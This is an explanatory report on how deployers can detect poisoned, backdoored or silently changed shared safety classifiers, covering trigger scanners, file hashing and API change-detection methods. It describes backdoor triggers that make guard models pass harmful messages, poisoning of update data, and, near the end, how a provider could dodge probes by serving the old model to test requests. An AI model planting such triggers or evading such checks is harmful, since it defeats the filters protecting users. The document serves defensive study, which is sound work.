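# Detecting Poisoned or Miscalibrated Safety Classifiers That Many Applications Share

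## What a shared safety classifier is and how it can go wrong

A safety classifier is a model that labels text or images as safe or unsafe. Companies that build products on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use safety classifiers to screen what users type and what the model replies. Many of these companies use a classifier from an AI or cloud company instead of training their own. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA all offer at least one. A *shared safety classifier* is a classifier that one organisation builds and many others use. The *provider* is the organisation that trains, updates or hosts it, and a *deployer* is an organisation that uses it in an application.

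Sharing a safety classifier is common. In *Gamma-Guard*, Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call guard models (safety classifiers that are themselves language models) the "default gate" in production systems for generative AI. Sharing saves a lot of work, since a good classifier needs thousands of labelled examples of unpleasant material. It also makes the deployer dependent on a component it did not build and often cannot inspect. Someone may corrupt the classifier, the provider may replace it with a version that behaves differently, or its scores may no longer mean what they did when the deployer set up its filter. Any of these can affect every application that uses the classifier on the same day, and the deployer's first difficulty is finding out that something has changed.

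### Where the classifier sits

Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, the guide to one hosted screening service, describes the usual sequence. A user sends a prompt to the application, the classifier inspects it, and the application passes it to the language model. The classifier then inspects the model's response before the user sees it. A deployer can use either check or both. The first is mainly meant to catch attacks, such as jailbreaks (messages written to get a model past its safety training). The second is meant to catch harmful or confidential material that the model produces anyway. Google Cloud advises deployers to configure the two checks separately because the risks differ.

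Even a sound classifier gives an application no protection unless other software acts on its verdicts. Model Armor has one mode that only logs violations and another that returns a verdict to block, but the calling application still has to do the blocking. According to *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide to its hosted classifier, an application can request moderation scores together with a generated reply, but the model generates the reply whatever the scores are. If the application streams the reply to the user, the scores arrive only once the full text exists, by which time the user may have read most of it.

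Some systems also use a fast classifier to select what a slower one reviews. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company does this in its own products for subjects such as biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers like those behind its moderation service pick out the relevant content, and a larger reasoning model then reviews it. This takes less compute than running the larger model on everything, but any relevant content that the small classifiers miss never reaches the larger model.

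### Two ways of sharing

The first way is for the provider to host the classifier. The deployer sends text or images to the provider's computers and gets a verdict back. OpenAI's moderation service works this way. It is free and covers thirteen categories of harm, from harassment to graphic violence. Google's Model Armor and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails are also hosted services. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes the Amazon service.

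Many different applications can rely on one classifier, as with Microsoft's hosted Azure AI Content Safety. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists online marketplaces, gaming companies, messaging platforms, media companies and suplliers of school software among the service's expected users. According to Microsoft, the service also powers the content filter inside Azure OpenAI, so a company that rents a language model there gets the classifier too. Many deployers also share a threshold, because Microsoft sets the text filter for a range of other language models in its catalogue to block at medium severity unless the deployer changes it.

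In the second way, the provider publishes the classifier's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and deployers download them and run the classifier on their own machines. Meta distributes Llama Guard 4 through the page *Llama Guard 4 12B* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The model has 12 billion parameters, reads text and images in both prompts and responses, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe" with a list of any categories violated. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in two sizes, the deployer writes a policy in ordinary language, and the model reads it together with the content to decide whether the content breaches the policy. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, which OpenRouter dates to June 4, 2026, covers prompts and responses in twelve languages.

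Hosted and downloaded classifiers have different faults. A hosted classifier can change overnight for everyone who uses it. A downloaded copy stays the same until the deployer replaces it, so the provider can't change it unexpectedly, but any flaw in the file remains in every such copy even after the provider has fixed its own. Some classifiers are available both ways. NVIDIA offers Meta's classifier as a service (NVIDIA, *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*), and OpenRouter sells access to Nemotron 3.5 by the token. Customers of these services see no more than customers of a closed one, but they can download the published weights and compare the answers.

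Deployers that run their own copies may have more in common than they realise. In March 2026, OpenAI released ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026), so two deployers may now share the policy text as well as the weights. Guard models also inherit from the general models they are built on. NVIDIA further trained Google's Gemma-3-4B-it to make Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B, and used the same Gemma model for another of its guards.

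### Scores, errors and faults

Most classifiers produce a *score*, a number for how likely the content is to be harmful. The deployer sets a *threshold* and blocks content that scores above it. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a still from a war film scores 0.86 for violence. A deployer with a threshold of 0.5 would block the image, while one with a threshold of 0.9 would allow it.

Other providers return grades instead of a number, and the same setting name can mean opposite things. Amazon's "High" filter strength is the strictest and blocks content that the classifier considers harmful with even low confidence. Google's "High" threshold is the most lenient and blocks only near-certain violations. Microsoft's "High" is also lenient and flags only the most severe content, although Microsoft labels it the most restrictive setting. A deployer that changes provider and keeps the same setting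 name may therefore turn a strict filter into a lax one, even though neither classifier is faulty. Amazon and Google also grade how confident the classifier is, while Microsoft's four levels for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm grade the severity of the content and so are not probabilities.

A classifier can make two kinds of error. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful items that it does not flag, and *recall* is one minus the miss rate. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the miss rate. The *base rate* is the share of all traffic that is harmful, which depends on the deployer's users, not on the classifier.

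Published accuracy figures are of limited use to a deployer. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports one number for each category, the area under the precision–recall curve. This summarises how well the model finds harmful items without flagging harmless ones across all possible thresholds, and 1 is perfect. The figure is 0.950 for sexual content but 0.637 for threatening harassment, so the same classifier can perform well in one category and only moderately in another. The sheet is dated June 2026, but its evaluations date from September 2024. A deployer cannot work out from these numbers what its own false positive rate will be at its chosen threshold.

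A classifier can miss harmful messages because of the product's limits, even when nothing has broken. Google Cloud states that Model Armor evaluates each message with no memory of the conversation and does not decode text in Base64 or a cipher.

A classifier is *calibrated* if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the items it scores 0.8 are harmful. A classifier can correctly rank worse content above milder content and still be miscalibrated, for example if only a third of the items it scores 0.8 are harmful. OpenAI describes its scores as the model's confidence, while *OpenAI Moderation*, Mozilla.ai's documentation for a library that wraps the same service, calls them calibrated. OpenAI's weaker description is the one to rely on, especially since calibration shifts with the base rate of harmful content, and a score that is right for one deployer's traffic may mislead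 another.

*Drift* is a change over time, in the classifier or in the traffic, that makes the verdicts less accurate. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its service and warns that policies built on the scores "may need recalibration over time". Traffic can change without any action by the provider, as users pick up new slang and attackers find new tricks that an unchanged classifier handles less well.

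*Poisoning* is the deliberate corruption of a model through its training data. OpenAI explains that the makers of a traditional safety classifier collect thousands of examples and label them under a written policy, but the classifier never sees the policy. It infers the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common. Anyone who can alter the examples can therefore poison the classifier by changing the rule it learns. Data collection also continues after launch, in what OpenAI describes as a continuous loop that mixes de-identified real-world data with expert labels and synthetic text. This keeps the classifier up to date, but it can also let text written by strangers into the training data. An attacker could exploit this, although OpenAI's description is not evidence that anyone has.

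A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input has a certain feature, called the *trigger*. The trigger might be an odd phrase that makes the classifier pass any message containing it. Backdoors are hard to find because the classifier behaves normally on all other input.

### What a deployer can see

Which checks a deployer can run depends on what the classifier gives back. There are roughly four levels of access.

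The lowest is a label only. In Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, the result for an attack in a user's prompt consists of two true-or-false values: whether the filter detected an attack, and whether it blocked the message. With only labels, a deployer can count flags, compare labels with human judgement, and repeatedly send a fixed list of inputs (a *probe set*) to see whether any label changes, but it can't tell when a label is close to changing.

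A label with a score gives the deployer more information than a label alone. If a harmless test message's score moves from 0.10 to 0.45 with a threshold of 0.5, the label stays "safe", but the deployer still gets a warning from the score. Deployers can also use scores to check calibration. Grades give more detail than labels alone but less than scores. The record in AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* has a confidence field with four possible values, so a shift is visible only when it crosses from one grade to the next.

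Some classifiers return a written reason with the label. Gpt-oss-safeguard does this, and Nemotron 3.5 can do it on request. A reviewer can then learn, for example, that the model flagged a recipe because it mentions a knife, which a score would not show. But the same model produces both the label and the reason, so a corrupted model's explanations may not reveal the corruption.

A deployer with the full weights can do all of this. If the model prints only a word, the deployer can also compute a score from the probability the model gave to "unsafe". It can keep a version fixed, examine the model's internal workings, and train it further. One provider may offer several levels of access. Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026) recounts that, at a 2026 hackathon for child-safety tools, OpenAI helped teams use both its hosted service, with category flags and scores, and the downloadable gpt-oss-safeguard.

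### One deployer, four faults

The numbers in this example are invented, for illustration only. Two hundred deployers share one classifier. One of them handles 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 0.5%, or 5,000, are harmful. The classifier catches 90% of the harmful messages and flags 1% of the harmless ones. On a normal day, then, it catches 4,500 harmful messages, misses 500, and raises 9,950 false flags out of 995,000 harmless messages. The share of flags that are right is

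4,500 / (4,500 + 9,950) = 31%.

More than two in three flags are wrong even though the classifier is working normally. Harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of the harmless messages produces more flags than correctly flagging most of the harmful ones.

The deployer sees the 14,450 flags but not most of the other figures. People have to read the flagged messages to learn how many flags are correct, and the 500 misses are unmarked among the 985,550 messages that the classifier passed. Four faults would change these figures as follows.

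| Condition | Flags a day | Change in flags | Recall | False positive rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 14,450 | – | 90% | 1% | 31% |
| (a) False positives triple | 34,350 | +138% | 90% | 3% | 13% |
| (b) One harmless subject always flagged | 15,440 | +7% | 90% | 1.1% | 29% |
| (c) A trigger hides 20 harmful messages | 14,432 | −0.1% | 89.64% | 1% | 31% |
| (d) "Safe" to everything | 0 | −100% | 0% | 0% | no flags |

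A careless update might cause fault (a) by raising the false positive rate from 1% to 3%. The classifier would then flag 19,900 more harmless messages a day. People would notice this without statistics, because the review queue would more than double and users would complain. Google Cloud tells deployers to monitor for sudden increases like this.

In fault (b), the classifier begins to flag every harmless message on one subject, such as a particular prescription drug. The deployer gets 1,000 such messages a day. The classifier flagged about 10 of them before the fault and now flags them all, so the total number of flags rises by 990, or 7%. A day with 7% more traffic would produce the same rise, as would an increase in the base rate from 0.5% to about 0.61%, though in that case most of the extra flags would be correct. Meanwhile, the service has stopped working for people who ask about the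 drug. Errors can also cluster like this without an attacker. Microsoft trained and tested its text models on eight languages and warns that false positive rates may vary in others.

Fault (c) is a backdoor. Each day 20 harmful messages contain the trigger, and the classifier passes all of them. It would have caught 18 of the 20 before, so the number caught falls from 4,500 to 4,482 and recall falls from 90% to 89.64%. A drop of 18 is too small to notice in the daily flag total, which would vary by about 120 either way by chance even if traffic were perfectly steady. The harm may still be serious. Recall counts every harmful message equally, but an attacker who plants a trigger will choose which messages to hide behind it, and they may be the worst of the 5,000.

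Fault (d) is the crudest. The classifier answers "safe" to everything. A change of format could cause this. If the classifier replies in text and the application blocks only replies containing the word "unsafe", a garbled reply counts as safe. OpenAI documents a similar behavior that is limited and deliberate. Several of its moderation categories, including harassment, work only on text, and an image sent without text gets a score of 0 in those categories. A deployer who reads that 0 as a clean result is mistaken, because the model did not check the image for those categories.

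At a million messages a day, a day with zero flags is an unmistakable sign of a fault. A deployer with 100 messages a day and the same rates would expect one or two flags, and would see none on nearly a quarter of normal days. Overall accuracy, the share of all messages that the classifier labels correctly, rises from 98.96% on a normal day to 99.5% under fault (d), because 99.5% of messages are harmless. A deployer that tracked only accuracy would therefore mistake the total loss of its filter for an improvement.

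*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives evidence that (b) and (c) are plausible. It found that poisoning about 1% of a guard model's update data could make the model flag up to 100% of a narrow class of harmless text, or miss up to 96% of attack messages that carried a trigger.

Given enough traffic, averages reveal faults (a) and (d), because those faults affect all of it. Averages hardly reveal faults (b) and (c), which affect 0.1% and 0.002% of messages, and better averages will not fix this. A deployer can find fault (b) by counting flags for each subject, provided that the right subject is on its list. To find fault (c) the same way, the deployer would have to count flags for each trigger, but it does not know what the trigger is.

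## The case for inspecting the model before use

A backdoor that hides 20 messages in a million will not show up in a deployer's traffic figures, but it must be somewhere in the classifier's weights. People who build model scanners conclude that the deployer should examine the weights before the classifier screens any traffic. Monitoring can catch a trigger only after an attacker has used it, when some harmful messages have already got through. *CSO-LLM* (2026), which presents a detection method for language models used as classifiers, says that defences of this kind "certify a model as safe before it is used".

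The case for inspection is stronger when many applications share a classifier, because two hundred deployers that run the same file need only one scan between them. If the scan recovers the trigger, whoever ran it can train the model to stop responding to that trigger or, as *CSO-LLM* suggests, use the trigger to catch attackers who try it. But a deployer can rely on the scan only if it knows that its own file is the one that was scanned.

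### Checking the file

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from every byte of a file. Changing a single byte gives a different hash, and for modern hash functions nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The provider publishes the hash, and the deployer recomputes it from the download and compares the two. An intruder who can replace the file can probably also replace a hash published on a web page, so providers can add a digital signature, which ties the hash to their identity. As *Sentry* (2025) describes, the user recomputes the hash and then verifies the signature. Sigstore, one signing system, also records each signature in a public log. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that the log shows who signed a file but not which site distributed it. That matters little for detecting tampering, because a file altered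 in transit would fail the check.

These checks are easy to run, and they stop anyone who breaks into a download site and swaps the weights. They prove that the deployer has the file the provider signed. But if poisoned examples got into the provider's training data, the provider will unknowingly sign a poisoned classifier, and the signature will be valid. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that no efficient way yet exists to bind evidence about the training data to the finished model. Even if one did, someone would still have to check the data for poison. Malware scanners don't help either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code hidden in model files, which ordinary security tools look for, from poisoned weights, where the model has learned the harmful behaviour.

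Many deployers also run a file that the provider never signed. People who run models on their own machines often download a compressed copy, usually made by a third party, that stores each weight in about four bits. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of such copies on Hugging Face. None recorded enough about how the copy was made for an outsider to rebuild it and compare hashes, partly because the file format has no field for some of the details. Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings for four of the repositories and rebuilt seven of eight files byte for byte, so better records would solve much of the problem. Whoever compresses a model can sign the copy, but that signature does not show that the copy is faithful to the original.

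Publishers often sign the weights but not the templates and settings files, according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026). The templates and settings determine what text the model reads, which for a guard model may include the safety policy. A deployer should therefore hash every file it loads and scan those same files instead of the provider's originals.

### How a trigger scan works

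A model's weights are billions of numbers with no readable rules among them, so a scanner has to look for a trigger by its effects. It adds candidate strings to ordinary messages and measures whether the model's behaviour changes. This is difficult because there are so many candidates. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. With 32,000 tokens, there are about a billion two-token strings and 33 trillion three-token strings.

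Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to shorten the list. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the backdoored models in their tests memorised the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner gets the model to repeat some of that text and looks for the trigger there, in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally precede a user's message and lets it continue writing. It does this with 510 different sampling settings. In the test models, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the base model.
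2. It groups similar outputs and picks out the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores it for signs that it is a trigger. It keeps the ten best.
4. It compares the model's replies with and without each of the ten. If any of them changes the replies enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

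The score in the third step is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts, and a lower score is more suspicious:

L = γ · L_attention + δ · L_entropy + ζ · L_divergence

The attention term measures how strongly the candidate influences the model's processing of the rest of the prompt. This influence is unusually low for a planted trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately. The entropy term measures how unpredictable the reply is, which falls when a trigger forces a particular answer. The divergence term measures how likely the model's normal reply still is when the candidate is present. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term.

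Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models. It detected 36 of the 41 that produced a fixed phrase when triggered, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, which is a good result but from a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time. The scanner is meant to work without knowledge of the planted behaviour, yet the researchers used different weights and a different final test for the two kinds of backdoor. A deployer would have to choose the weights and the test without knowing which kind of backdoor might be present.

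A scanner can often succeed without finding the exact trigger, because other strings can also set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. One of the five successes on insecure code came from a string that hardly resembled the real trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful behaviour. There is no guarantee, however, that every backdoor will respond to inexact triggers.

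The method assumes that the trigger is a fixed phrase and that the model learned it in fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a general model to a task. When the trigger was a topic discussed in a certain tone, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found that only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to it. That experiment used plain sampling instead of the scanner's full procedure, so it is evidence against relying on memorisation alone but doesn't directly test the scanner. Triggers that a model learns in its original training may be even harder to find. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) suggests that they work through the model's normal processing, in which case a search for abnormal processing may miss them.

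Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test the scanner on safety classifiers, and it would need changes to work on them. Its test prompts are simple, harmless questions. A classifier with a trigger that hides harmful messages would label those questions "safe" with or without the trigger, so the scanner would detect no difference. The deployer would have to use harmful messages as test prompts instead. The entropy term would also be less useful, since a classifier's reply is a single, fairly predictable word even without the trigger.

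### A test on 800 backdoored models

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, some of them classifiers, from six general models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each model has one of four planted behaviours: it answers harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse, turns negative in tone, turns negative about one named person, or labels harmful messages "safe". Deployers of safety classifiers have most reason to fear the last of these. The researchers made the classifiers by instructing and training chat models to answer "safe" or "unsafe". Purpose-built guard models like Llama Guard may behave somewhat differently.

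The benchmark gives the defender the model's weights and the behaviour to look for. The defender does not have the training data or a trusted clean copy of the model, and does not know what the trigger is or whether one exists. In the companion post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes and colleagues explain that the defender must know the behaviour because models have many harmless habits that work like backdoors. For example, a model answers in Spanish if a message begins with "Respond Spanish:". A scanner looking for any conditional behaviour would report all of these habits.

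Safety classifiers meet this requirement unusually well. A deployer knows the two bad behaviours to look for, passing harmful content and blocking harmless content, and a simple program can score the answers because they are single words. However, the benchmark covers only the passing of harmful content, so it gives no evidence on whether inspection can find a planted fault that blocks harmless messages on one subject.

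The simplest method tested is a look-up, which adds each of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, plus the planted trigger, to about 150 test prompts. It then ranks the candidates by attack success rate, the share of prompts on which the planted behaviour appears. This requires about 3.6 million short queries for each model, which is a lot but feasible for anyone running a small classifier on their own hardware.

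The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Three gradient-based searches never recovered it. Such a search starts from an arbitrary string and repeatedly replaces tokens, choosing each replacement by using the model's gradients to estimate its effect on the output. The searches found strings that produced the unwanted behaviour, but these were ordinary jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues describe these searches only for the other three behaviours, so it is not clear how well the searches would work on a classifier.

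The results on classifiers were mixed. With Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, the planted trigger made the classifier label 83% to 100% of unsafe prompts as safe, and nothing comparable turned up in the matching clean models. With OLMo-3-7B, the trigger ranked 23rd, behind 22 strings that nobody had planted. With Llama-3.1-8B, the backdoor worked on at most 15% of prompts, so there was little to find.

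The look-up failed on the classifier built on Qwen3-4B. The planted trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random candidates also flipped the label to "safe", so the ranking was not evidence that the top candidate had been planted. A deployer could still learn from the result that the classifier is unfit for use, whether or not anyone tampered with it, because adding almost any word to a harmful message makes it pass. An ordinary test might miss this problem. For the strongest classifier backdoor in a model of that size, only 1% of harmful prompts passed without the trigger. Hughes and colleagues similarly suggest treating a broadly jailbreakable model as suspicious in itself. The look-up couldn't identify the planted trigger, which the deployer would need to search its logs for attacks.

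### Separating triggers from accidents

Any scanner that ranks strings by their effect will face this confusion, because models have weaknesses that nobody planted. *DISTIL* (2025) reports that image scanners can also raise false alarms on clean models, because small distortions can fool a model that has no planted trigger, and the scanner can mistake them for one.

Hughes and colleagues try to separate the two with a measure based on curvature, meaning how the model's sensitivity to its own weights changes as the input changes. It is easiest to explain for a model that should refuse a harmful request. Let B(θ, x) be a number read from inside the model that shows how strongly it is inclined to refuse the input x, where θ stands for its weights. The measure uses the mixed second derivative

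M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x,

which describes how a small change in the input alters the effect of the weights on refusal. The size of M, written σ₁, is its largest singular value, or roughly the greatest such effect that any small change in the input can have. For each candidate string c, the scanner computes

ρ(c) = σ₁ with c added / σ₁ without it.

When the model refuses normally, its refusal depends heavily on those weights, so σ₁ is large. The idea is that a jailbreak makes the model less likely to refuse but leaves most of this dependence intact, whereas a planted trigger makes the computation bypass those weights. If σ₁ falls from 10 to 4 when the scanner adds a string, the ratio ρ is 0.4 and the string looks planted. If σ₁ falls only to 9, ρ is 0.9 and the string looks like a jailbreak.

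In the experiments, keeping only candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30% and a ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the false triggers and kept nearly all the planted ones. The paper's methods section gives the ρ cut-off as 0.70, so deployers don't have one agreed value to use. In the companion post, Hughes and colleagues report that combining curvature with the refusal reading recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for gradient search.

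This is a real improvement, but the paper reports the curvature measure, like the gradient searches, only for the other three behaviours. For a classifier, B could be the model's internal preference for the answer "unsafe", which is easy enough to define, and somebody should test it. Methods that read a model's internals call for some caution, since Qin, Hua and colleagues reliably recovered triggers this way in toy settings but failed in all their realistic ones.

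General benchmarks cannot replace a scan, because a deployer learns almost nothing about backdoors from normal benchmark scores. Across four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the backdoored models' average accuracy stayed within about 2.5% of that of matching clean models. Scores on one test, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, changed by up to 10%, and Hughes and colleagues propose watching them for signs of tampering. But the score fell for the refusal backdoor and rose for the two that changed the model's tone, and a defender could detect the change only by comparing the model with a clean one trained in the same way, which the defender does not have.

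### What a deployer can scan

The look-up had a large advantage that a real defender would lack, because the pool was built to include the true trigger and the researchers added each candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. Ranking the true trigger first in 14 of 28 cases therefore shows only how well the method recognises a trigger that is already on the list. This limitation is minor for a one-token trigger, because a defender can try the whole vocabulary at both the start and the end of the message. Trying every two-token trigger would take about 150 billion queries with 32,000 tokens and 150 prompts, and a trigger that depends on a subject or writing style may not be on any list of strings.

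*What the Model Cannot See* (2026) found the same gap with a different method. The true trigger ranked first among 192 candidates on every suspect model, but a step-by-step search from a random start never found it, because the score was almost no help until the search was already close. The paper recommends the method for verifying suspected triggers, not for discovering unknown ones. A deployer could collect leaked text as Bullwinkel and colleagues do, then run the look-up on the strings in it. This seems the best scan available for a downloaded classifier, although neither group tested the combination and there are theoretical limits on what any search can guarantee.

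A clean scan lowers the probability that a classifier has a backdoor, and lowers it more if the scanner finds more backdoors. Suppose, for illustration, that one classifier in 100 has a backdoor. If the scanner finds 88% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.12%. If it finds only half, because many triggers are not fixed phrases, the probability falls to about 0.5%. If a scanner finds 88% of backdoors but also flags 5% of clean models, only about 15% of the models it flags will have a backdoor, so a flagged model should be examined more closely before anyone is accused. Even so, a scan that halves the risk is worth running on a classifier that will screen millions of messages. Hughes and colleagues ran their scanner on a single graphics card for models of up to about 13 billion parameters.

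These checks are of little use to customers of a hosted service. Without the file, they cannot check a hash, extract leaked text or compute curvature, and Microsoft states that its scanner does not work on models that users can reach only through an API (a connection to the provider's servers). The look-up is a partial exception because it needs only labels. At ten requests a second, a customer could send the 3.6 million queries in a little over four days, if the provider allowed it, but the result would apply only to the version running at the time. Only the provider can inspect a hosted classifier before use, so customers must either trust the provider's result or test the answers they receive, by repeating fixed inputs or checking single decisions for consistency.

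## The case for watching for unannounced changes

Researchers who audit hosted models do so by repeating fixed inputs. They point out that developers who build on a hosted model rely on it to stay the same but have no practical way to check that it does. A change to a safety classifier can make a deployer's threshold unsuitable. The deployer chooses that threshold by looking at the scores one version of the classifier gives to the deployer's own traffic, and the same threshold means little for any other version. If the provider switches versions, the deployer needs to know, because its filter may now be stricter or laxer than the one it tested.

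This can happen even if the new version is no worse. Suppose an update keeps the ranking of messages but lowers their scores, so that a message that used to score 0.60 now scores 0.50. OpenAI's published accuracy figures would stay the same, because they depend only on the ranking. But a deployer that blocks messages scoring above 0.50 would now pass those that used to score between 0.50 and 0.60. In September 2024, OpenAI announced a change in what its scores mean. According to *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, it calibrated the new model's scores to reflect the likelihood of a match. That is a stronger claim than OpenAI's current guide makes, and a threshold chosen for the old model might not have suited the new one.

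### Pinning a version

The simplest protection is *version pinning*, or requesting a dated version of the classifier by name. The provider can point an alias such as "latest" at a new model at any time. OpenAI offers dated versions of *omni-moderation-latest* so that "performance and behavior remain consistent", but it lists only one, from September 2024, and the alias points to it. OpenAI still named that version as the service's model in June 2026, so pinning has made no difference so far, but it will when OpenAI releases a new version. The code examples in OpenAI's guide use the alias, so a deployer that copies them has not pinned a version.

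Mistral also offers pinning. In the examples in its *Moderation & Guardrailing*, the application requests mistral-moderation-2603, the March 2026 version, and the response repeats that name, so a deployer can log the version with each verdict. Customers of any other hosted classifier should check its documentation for a dated name to request and a version name in each response.

Pinned versions eventually expire. Mistral deprecated its previous version on March 31, 2026, and OpenAI shut off its older text-moderation models in October 2025. OpenAI's standard API rejects requests for a model after its shutdown date. An application that is pinned to that model and lets messages through when the classifier returns an error would lose its filter that day.

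Pinning a version also fixes only the name that the deployer requests. The deployer cannot see which weights are behind that name, and the provider may change the hardware or software that runs them, which can shift the scores slightly. Deployers who pin a version therefore still have reason to check for changes, and researchers have developed several cheap ways to do it.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

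A language model chooses each token by computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some services return the logarithms of the few highest probabilities along with the reply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use these numbers as a fingerprint for the model. They send the model the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually 20 of them.

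The numbers vary a little even when the model stays the same, because the provider processes each request in a batch with other customers' requests and on different machines. The method therefore compares averages from two sets of readings:

S = (1/n) · Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i in the first and second set, and n is the number of different tokens seen. A permutation test checks whether S is larger than noise would produce, and the deployer doesn't need to know the noise's distribution to use it. The test pools all the readings, splits them at random into two groups many times, and recomputes S each time. If only 1% of the random splits give a value as large as the original S, the p-value is 0.01.

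One letter is enough because further training usually changes all of a model's weights, which slightly changes its answer to everything. Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models, and it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Given an altered and an unaltered model, it assigned the higher S to the altered one 91.5% of the time. The figure for a test using 100 algebra questions was 87.8%, but the two uncertainty ranges overlap, so the method may not be more accurate. It is clearly cheaper, since hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents instead of $332.

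The researchers then followed 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) at 10 providers, hourly, for more than four months. Each hour they compared the latest 24 readings with the previous 24. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its own recent average. This very strict limit reduced the risk of false alarms across about 375,000 hourly checks, or 42.8 years of combined observation. With a limit of three standard deviations and normally distributed noise, they could have expected about 500 false alarms.

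The rule found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, which customers might have expected to be the most stable. None affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers had no way to confirm the changes. They asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

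Many services do not support the method. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. Providers can also interfere with it unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through OpenRouter, which makes a one-token check impossible there.

### Inputs on which the model is undecided

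*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that needs only the text of the reply. It relies on *border inputs*, for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. The test uses the lowest possible temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among likely tokens. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the most likely token. If one token leads clearly, a small change in the model doesn't alter the choice, so the tester learns nothing. If two are tied, the answer varies between requests, and a tiny change in the model is enough to break the tie.

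With two candidate tokens, the evidence that each reply gives about a small change is proportional to

p(1 − p) / T²

where p is the probability of the first token and T is the temperature. At T = 0.01, an exact tie gives 2,500. If one token leads by just 0.1 in the model's raw scores, the same formula gives less than 0.5.

Rounding and run-to-run noise make exact ties common in practice, though in theory they should almost never occur. B3IT finds them by sending random short inputs three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer, called border inputs. With 1,000 inputs per endpoint, Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 73% of 131 commercial endpoints. Border inputs for one model don't help find those for another, so a deployer has to search again after every version change.

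The tester sends each border input 50 times to establish the normal mix of answers, and three times at each later check. The simplest test raises an alarm if a token appears in one set of answers and never in the other. This almost never misses a broken tie between two tokens. But when two tokens are equally likely, three answers will all agree one time in four (2 × ½³), so this test would often raise false alarms on a single input. In the field, the researchers averaged over up to five inputs and reported a change only if the difference from the normal mix stayed above a set level for at least four days. A deployer of a safety filter who doesn't want to wait that long can send each input more times instead.

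On altered test models, B3IT scored 0.90, on the same scale as the 91.5% above, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The next best text-only method scored 0.88 and cost $67. The researchers also checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company that had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. A customer who requested the old model by its full name, including the version number, would have got the new one.

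### Tests that look like ordinary traffic

A provider could easily recognise an hourly request containing the letter "x". If it wanted to hide a change, it could answer those requests with the old model and everyone else's with the new one. An honest provider has no reason to do this, but a reseller that saves money by running a cheaper copy does.

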